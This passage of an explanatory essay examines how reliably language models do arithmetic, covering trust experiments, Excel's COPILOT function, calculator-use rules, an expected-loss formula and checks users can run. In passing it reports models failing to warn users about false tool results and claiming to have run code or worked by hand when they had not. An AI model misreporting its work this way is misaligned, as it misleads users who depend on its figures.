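The August 2025 sample came from a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected people's decisions as well as their beliefs. They gave 604 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a reply of about 100 words from an invented language model called Theta. Half of the replies gave the correct answer. Independently of that, half contradicted themselves in the explanation. One reply first said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

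Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made almost no difference to this overall rate. The video did affect how they reacted to contradictions. Across all groups, agreement was 85% when the reply was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among those who had watched the machine video, agreement fell further, from 87% to 57%.

The extra suspicion had no obvious benefit in this study, because a reply that contradicted itself was as likely to be correct as one that didn't. The results therefore don't establish that people should think of language models as machines. Participants got about 45% of the questions right with either kind of reply, which is worse than tossing a coin. The researchers had picked questions outside common knowledge, and they suggest that participants may have started with mistaken beliefs about some of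 the answers. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of a mistake, so noticing one would be more useful.

The experiment gives little reason to expect that thinking of a model as a machine would help someone catch a wrong total. None of its questions was a sum, and a total given alone has no explanation that could contradict it. The machine video could have helped with a sum only if the model had shown its steps and one of them disagreed with the total.

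Using an unreliable model for eight short tasks also lowered people's opinion of language models somewhat. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 for people who gave ratings before the tasks and 5.41 for people who did the tasks first. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79.

### Testing both comparisons on calculation

The two comparisons lead to different expectations about sums.

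| | If it were like a computer | If it were like a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question | Always the same total | Sometimes a different total |
| Mistakes | Only from a faulty formula or input | Slips, more often in harder sums |
| Limits | An error message | An admission of doubt, or a calculator |
| Correction | A repaired formula stays repaired | The person remembers next time |
| Responsibility | Lies with the people who make and use it | Partly lies with the colleague |

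Language models are sometimes as consistent as computers and sometimes as inconsistent as colleagues. In the June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math*, three leading models got every multiplication right on every attempt, as a computer would. On 300-digit sums, even the best models Mohsenvand tested made occasional mistakes, as a person would. Models can also repeat the same wrong answer to a question about rules, like a spreadsheet with a bad formula. For example, three chatbots gave Rivet's client the same wrong answer about New York tax.

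Mistakes are harder to compare, because human errors follow patterns too. In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton found that many children who got subtractions wrong were applying a faulty rule quite consistently. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 to 52 − 38 instead of 14. Adults who get a times-table question wrong often give the answer to a neighbouring one, such as 63 or 48 for 7 × 8.

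Some of the models' mistakes resemble these. People forget to carry, and children learning decimals may rank 9.11 above 9.9, apparently for the same reason as the models Ni describes. But no accountant would become more accurate whenever the number of digits was a multiple of three, as GPT-5 did, or shift a number by three places because of how it was split into tokens. And few people who can't multiply 47 by 86 would still reliably get right whether the answer's tens digit is odd or even, as one Qwen model did.

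Comparing a model to a colleague also misleads people about which questions it is likely to get wrong. People who expect it to make mistakes where a person would, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did, will check its answers to questions that people find hard instead of the answers most likely to be wrong.

Comparing a model to a colleague works much better when the model has a code interpreter. It then resembles a colleague with a spreadsheet, who gets the arithmetic right but may still choose the wrong rule, input or formula. Someone who knows how office spreadsheets go wrong has a fair idea of where to look for the model's mistakes.

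Neither comparison is a good guide to how a language model signals its limits. A pocket calculator displays an error when a number is too large for it, and a careful colleague says "I'm not sure about this one". A language model can produce that sentence too, but often doesn't when it matters. The models that Yang and colleagues tested with a faulty tool seldom warned the user when they passed on a false result. People also hide their doubts or miss their own mistakes, but a manager can usually learn which employees do so.

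Correction is another weak point for both. The Microsoft article advises users to point out a model's errors so that it can learn and improve. This can help within a conversation, because the correction becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next reply. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, so a new conversation starts without the correction unless the product has saved a note of it. Correction can also fail within a conversation, as it did when Husk kept objecting to ChatGPT's count of the letter e in "seventeen".

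Briefing a model before a task works better than correcting it afterwards. GLM-4.6V, for instance, did far better on clinical calculations when Krohn-Grimberghe put the rules in the prompt. A new employee would benefit from the same instructions but would need them only once, whereas the user or the software has to give them to a model every time.

When it comes to responsibility, a language model is better compared to a tool than to a colleague. *Does my toaster love me?*, an essay on AI at work, points out that a calculator is useful because its answers are right, not just because it is fast. When a chatbot gets something wrong, its defenders tend to tell users that they should have phrased the question differently or checked the sources. The essay argues that companies can shift the blame to users this way only because people have stopped thinking of the product as a tool, from which they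 would demand reliability.

Mollick also holds the user responsible for delegated work, and advises people to delegate mainly where they have enough expertise to judge the result. This advice is prudent, but it excludes many of the people who most want help, such as someone filling in a tax return for the first time. The taxpayer owes any missing tax no matter who did the calculation. An accountant who made the mistake might have to pay compensation or could lose a licence, but a language model can't be held accountable in either way.

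## What rules have been proposed for dividing the work?

A wrong figure usually harms the person who relies on it, so users and developers need rules for which calculations to leave to a language model. Some advisers say the model should not be used for calculation at all, and others say it should call a calculator every time. AI companies mostly let the model choose when to use one. A few researchers want to improve the model until it no longer needs one.

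### Keep the model away from the numbers

In August 2025 Microsoft began testing a function called COPILOT in its spreadsheet program, Excel. When a user typed a formula such as `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)`, Excel sent the request and the contents of those cells to a language model and put the reply in the sheet. On the function's support page, Microsoft told users to avoid it for numerical calculations and to use ordinary formulas such as SUM, AVERAGE and IF "for any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility".

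The function could return a different result each time Excel recalculated the sheet, and Microsoft warned that results might also change when it updated the model. Microsoft suggested that users who wanted a fixed result paste the value over the formula. That stops the figure from changing, but the sheet no longer shows where it came from.

The warning applied to a function that passed the cells directly to a model. Other companies were already trying a different design. ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* mentions Perplexity Labs, a rival tool that could write and run code to organise data and apply formulas.

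*Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function* (Bastick, 2025), an article on the website of the accountants' professional body ICAEW, soon gave an example of the function making calculation errors. A request for quarterly sales totals worked. Bastick then gave the function the first-year sales and annual growth rates of five products and asked for five years of figures. The resulting table looked convincing, but every number in the final year was wrong. One cell contained 22,517 instead of 22,497, an error of 0.09%, which is too small for a rough estimate to reveal.

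Bastick also complained that the cells showed the request but not the calculation. In an ordinary spreadsheet, a reviewer can click on a cell and see that it multiplies last year's sales by the growth rate. The article is one writer's test, not a professional standard, and the function used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. A leading model of late 2026 would probably get the table right, but a reviewer still couldn't see how it had calculated the figures.

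On 13 August 2026, Microsoft announced that it would remove Excel's COPILOT function, which was still in testing, on 14 September. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) says that the change helps "streamline the Copilot experience" and directs users to a chat pane beside the spreadsheet. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reports that the company gave no technical reason and guesses that the cause was running costs, legal risk or security. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* also says that the explanation lacked detail. The shutdown therefore isn't evidence that Microsoft considered the function too inaccurate.

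Developers can apply the same rule to their own products. Copes (2026), in *Don't let the LLM do the math*, describes StackPlan, a website that recommends combinations of online services for running an app and estimates what they will cost each month. It works in three stages:

1. A database holds each provider's prices and the date from which each price applies.
2. Ordinary code finds suitable services, calculates their cost and ranks them.
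3. A language model receives the finished results and writes an explanation.

The page displays the prices from the second stage, so an invented price in the explanation can't change them. The code also calculates in whole cents, because many programming languages store decimals only approximately and give 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004.

Copes gives two reasons for the rule. One, that models are bad at arithmetic, is much weaker now that leading models can do sums of this size, at least when they reason first. The other, that a model can't have learned a price that changed after its training, still holds. Copes also values being able to test the code automatically, since the same inputs must always produce the same prices.

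The developer has to build the database and the cost calculation and keep both up to date. This arrangement also handles only calculations that someone has foreseen, so it suits a price comparison site better than a chatbot that takes any question. Although Copes calls the explanation "decoration", a customer who reads $47 in the text and $52 in the table may not know which to believe.

Under a milder version of the rule, the model chooses the calculation and a spreadsheet computes the result. In its instructions for making Excel files, Anthropic tells Claude to always write formulas instead of working out values in Python and pasting them in. Formulas keep the sheet up to date when someone changes an input, and they let a reader see which cells went into a total. The instruction isn't a precaution against bad arithmetic, since Python's values would normally be right.

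### Call a calculator for every sum

A University of Virginia course page answers a question from someone whose AI agent kept doing maths itself instead of using the calculator provided. The answer, which reads like a chatbot's reply, recommends telling the model to call the calculator every time, "even for simple operations like 2+2". It also suggests giving the model examples to imitate. In one, a user asks for 15 + 27 and the model sends the sum to the calculator, which returns 42.

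Calling a tool even to add 15 and 27, which almost any model can do unaided, means nobody has to decide which sums are easy enough to do without one. The studies of tool use found that models often make that decision badly.

But an instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will call the tool, so the page suggests a second program that checks each reply. If a reply contains a calculation but the model made no tool call, the program rejects the reply and prompts the model to try again. Recognising a calculation is hard because the program can't rely on digits. "Your invoice of 15 March is for $42" may involve no arithmetic, and "you've spent about half your budget" involves arithmetic without containing any digits. The page includes a call to a function for recognising calculations but doesn't explain how the function would work.

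Each call also takes a little time and money. *llm calculations v02*, a log of test runs from July 2026, includes an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, multiplying 347 by 147. It answered 50,909 on its own and 51,009, the correct product, with a calculator. The call appears to have added about 0.8 seconds and $0.00012, mainly because the model processed 244 tokens instead of 46. At that rate, 8,000 calls would cost about a dollar, though one multiplication by one model is only a rough guide to the price.

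xAI's *Code Execution Tool*, a guide for developers who use the company's Grok models, is more selective. It recommends running code for exact calculations, work with several steps, and checking results. One of its examples asks for the compound interest on $10,000 at 5% a year for ten years. The balance at the end is 10,000 × 1.05¹⁰, or $16,288.95, so the interest is $6,288.95. A model can report either number, and a calculator won't notice if it picks the wrong one.

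xAI also recommends a low temperature for mathematical work, but a model that tends to choose the wrong formula will then choose it more consistently.

### Leave the choice to the model

At most AI companies, the model determines by default whether to use an available tool. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, it does so based on the prompt, and developers can override this with a setting called `tool_choice`. A company can therefore use the same model to build one product that always calls a calculator and another that leaves the choice open.

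Anthropic publishes some of the instructions it gives Claude about such choices in *System Prompts*. A system prompt is text that a company puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. In the July and September 2024 prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to think through maths problems step by step before giving a final answer, but doesn't mention a calculator.

Anthropic once gave its models more detailed instructions for counting. In February 2025, it used the system prompt to tell Claude 3.7 to number each word, letter or character before answering. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, noticed that Anthropic had dropped this passage by May. Willison reads system prompts partly as lists of things that models used to get wrong, and wondered whether the new models could count without the reminder. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right number of Rs in "strawberry"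 both times he asked. Two correct answers are weak evidence, but the change fits the general improvement in models.

The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 tells Claude to finish what it starts, which includes checking its work by "running the analysis tool or working through test cases manually". That passage allows either method and sets no limit on how large a number Claude may handle without a tool. More specific instructions may exist elsewhere, since the published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, as Willison pointed out in April 2026. He considers those descriptions arguably more important for getting the most out of Claude, and he obtained them by asking Claude for a copy.

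Under the same prompt, however, Claude should avoid confident financial recommendations and remind people that it isn't a financial adviser. The reminder may discourage people from relying on an answer, but it doesn't help them tell correct figures from wrong ones, because it comes with both.

Letting the model decide when to use a calculator avoids needless calls. It also reduces accuracy less than it used to, because the leading models now get most ordinary sums right without one. But the user may not be able to tell whether the model used the calculator.

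### Build the arithmetic into the model

Bie and colleagues accept that a calculator or special training could probably fix the addition errors they found. But they argue that developers are unlikely to build a reliable general-purpose system if they have to discover and patch each weakness separately. They conclude that systems able to add without specialised tools will need new designs, new data and new training methods. They also consider the possibility that language models are the wrong tools for tasks with a single correct answer.

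Some researchers have tried to improve the network by changing how a transformer tracks each token's position, which matters in addition because a digit's value depends on its place. Others have attached a symbolic system, which follows exact rules. Bie and colleagues cite OccamLLM, a 2024 system described in its paper's title as "fast and exact language model arithmetic in a single step". Such a design is meant to match a calculator's accuracy without the delay of writing a request to a separate tool and waiting for the reply. The attached system can't interpret what the user meant, however, so something else still has to choose the right numbers and operation.

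In Mohsenvand's column-by-column system, the network does the arithmetic itself, but it needs an ordinary program to guide it. The leading general-purpose models can now add 100-digit numbers without such help if they reason first. They still need many more steps than a calculator, so a tool call is the better choice for someone who only wants a total.

A better reason to want it is that a model that can estimate a result has some chance of detecting when its calculator returns nonsense, or when the model itself entered 30 instead of 0.3. The tests with a faulty tool showed that detecting an error isn't enough by itself, but a model that can't estimate the answer has nothing to compare the output with.

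### When is a direct answer good enough?

These rules conflict partly because their supporters have different uses in mind, and a rule that suits one use may waste time in another. Copes can write code for a few calculations that thousands of customers will need, whereas a person at a restaurant has one sum to do and a phone to do it on.

The choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that a direct answer is wrong, L the average loss if nobody notices the mistake, and C the cost of calling a tool and checking what it did. Using the tool is worth it when it prevents more loss than it costs, so a direct answer is reasonable when

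p × L < C

Dividing by L gives the highest acceptable error rate, C / L. The formula assumes that the tool removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, p should be the difference between the error rates with and without the tool. Suppose a model overlooks an invoice line one time in a thousand, whether it adds the lines itself or copies them into a program. The program doesn't reduce that risk, so p shouldn't include it.

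If four people split a restaurant bill of $86.40 equally, each owes $21.60. Everyone would object if the model said $216, so only fairly small mistakes are likely to go unnoticed. Suppose that such a mistake costs someone $5 on average, that time is worth $20 an hour, and that typing the division into a phone takes nine seconds. The typing then costs 5 cents, so the acceptable error rate is $0.05 / $5, or 1%.

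A good model almost certainly does better than that on such an easy division. Even on four-digit multiplications, which are much harder, GPT-5.5's direct answers were wrong only 1.5% of the time. So there is no need to check, although anyone who does so with a calculator loses only 5 cents.

An unnoticed mistake on a 30-line invoice for several thousand dollars might cost $200 on average, including uncollected money and the time spent fixing the mistake. Typing the 30 amounts into a spreadsheet takes about three minutes, or $1 of someone's time. The acceptable error rate would then be 1 / 200, or 0.5%.

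The model has to carry out 29 additions to reach this total. If each had a chance of one in 5,000 of going wrong, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one mistake would be

1 − (1 − 0.0002)²⁹ ≈ 0.58%

The expected loss is 0.0058 × $200, or $1.16, slightly more than the cost of typing in the amounts. With a somewhat better model, the direct answer would be cheaper.

But an office often already has the amounts in a spreadsheet. Writing a SUM formula then takes a few seconds, and there is no longer a reason for a direct answer. The table gives the acceptable error rate for both examples when the tool is harder or easier to use. For the automatic call, we use the time and price from the GPT-3.5 Turbo log and assume that the user doesn't check the result further.

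| Situation | Cost of the tool | Loss from an unnoticed mistake | Acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill, user types it into a phone | 5 cents | $5 | 1% |
| Restaurant bill, chatbot calls a calculator automatically | 0.5 cents | $5 | 0.1% |
| Invoice, user types 30 amounts into a spreadsheet | $1 | $200 | 0.5% |
| Invoice, amounts already in a spreadsheet | 5 cents | $200 | 0.025% |

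The automatic call costs only half a cent, so a developer can reasonably follow the course page's advice and use a calculator for everything, even though a diner needn't bother with one. Nearly all of that half cent is the value of the user's waiting time, and about a fortieth is the fee for the extra tokens.

The formula can also be used to decide when to write special code, as Copes did. Code that costs $5,000 to build adds 5 cents to each price estimate if it produces 100,000 of them. If it produces only 100, it adds $50 to each, and a general-purpose code interpreter would make more sense.

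When people decide whether to give work to a model, their least reliable estimate is usually how long checking will take. Bastick expects that accountants who let AI build their spreadsheets will spend the time they save looking for errors, and cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR measured a slowdown of about 20%. The study covered programming with older tools, so it shows only that such estimates can be badly wrong.

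Average loss is also the wrong measure when one mistake could be disastrous. If a wrong drug dose caused harm equivalent to $100,000 and a check cost $1, an error rate of one in 100,000 would be acceptable by this measure, but few clinics would be satisfied with it.

### What ten correct answers prove

To use this test, someone needs to know p, and trying the model on a few sums says very little about it. Suppose that it gets ten out of ten right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

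p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If a model gets ten sums of one kind right in a row, that rules out only error rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that gets a quarter of such sums wrong would still get ten in a row right more than one time in twenty.

To show that the rate is below some small value p, the number of tests n has to be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is no more than 0.05. This gives

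n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests with no mistakes, or about 4,700 if there is one mistake.

The acceptable rates in the table therefore require very different amounts of testing. A diner would need about 300 correct answers to be confident of an error rate below 1%, far more than they could check during a meal. The office that types in its invoices would need about 600. The one that already has them in a spreadsheet would need about 12,000, and could use a SUM formula instead.

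These numbers also hold only if every test resembles the real task. A model's score on three thousand sums of two numbers is weak evidence of how it will handle invoices with 30 lines, and its score when it reasons first is weak evidence of how it will do when it answers at once. The old results may no longer apply after the company updates the model. Microsoft has warned that COPILOT formulas could change their results for this reason, and the warning would apply to most chatbots too.

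Testing a model also requires someone to know the right answers. For 3,000 invoices, they would surely get them from a spreadsheet, which would already give them all the totals. Testing on this scale makes sense for a developer choosing a model for many customers, but an individual would do better to use the spreadsheet.

Anyone can read what a SUM formula does, so it doesn't need thousands of trials. The user only has to confirm that it covers the right cells.

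### What a user can check

Users can first look for a record that a program did the calculation. Some products display the code or expression with its output. meinGPT's *Calculator*, a help page for a chat product with a built-in calculator, says the tool returns both the expression and the result. The page recommends that the assistant show the exact expression before the answer to any calculation with several steps.

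A record made by the software is much better evidence that code ran than the model's reply is. The model can write "I calculated this with Python" or write out neat arithmetic without running anything, just as Claude described carrying the 1 when it had used another method. If the product keeps no visible record, the user can ask for a spreadsheet with live formulas and change one amount by $100. The total should also change by $100. If it stays the same, it is probably a pasted number rather than a formula.

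The next step is to compare the inputs with the original document. For the 30-line invoice, the code or spreadsheet should contain 30 amounts, and any refunds should have a minus sign. Checking that the first and last lines are there can catch a range that stops one row early, which is easy to miss.

The user needs to check the formula separately. An invoice might apply a discount before tax or after it, and a percentage might appear as 30 when the program expects 0.3. For a tax bill or a drug dose, the user also has to find the current rule in an official source. A user who can't judge the formula can ask someone who can, and a visible formula makes it much easier for that person to help.

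Finally, the user can estimate how large the answer should be. If most of the 30 lines are between $150 and $250, the total should be between $4,500 and $7,500. A total of $61,400 probably has a digit or a decimal point in the wrong place. The estimate takes a few seconds and works even when the model gives only the answer. It wouldn't expose a mistake as small as the one in Bastick's table, where 22,517 looked just as plausible as 22,497. To find that, the user would have to redo the calculation with a calculator or a spreadsheet.
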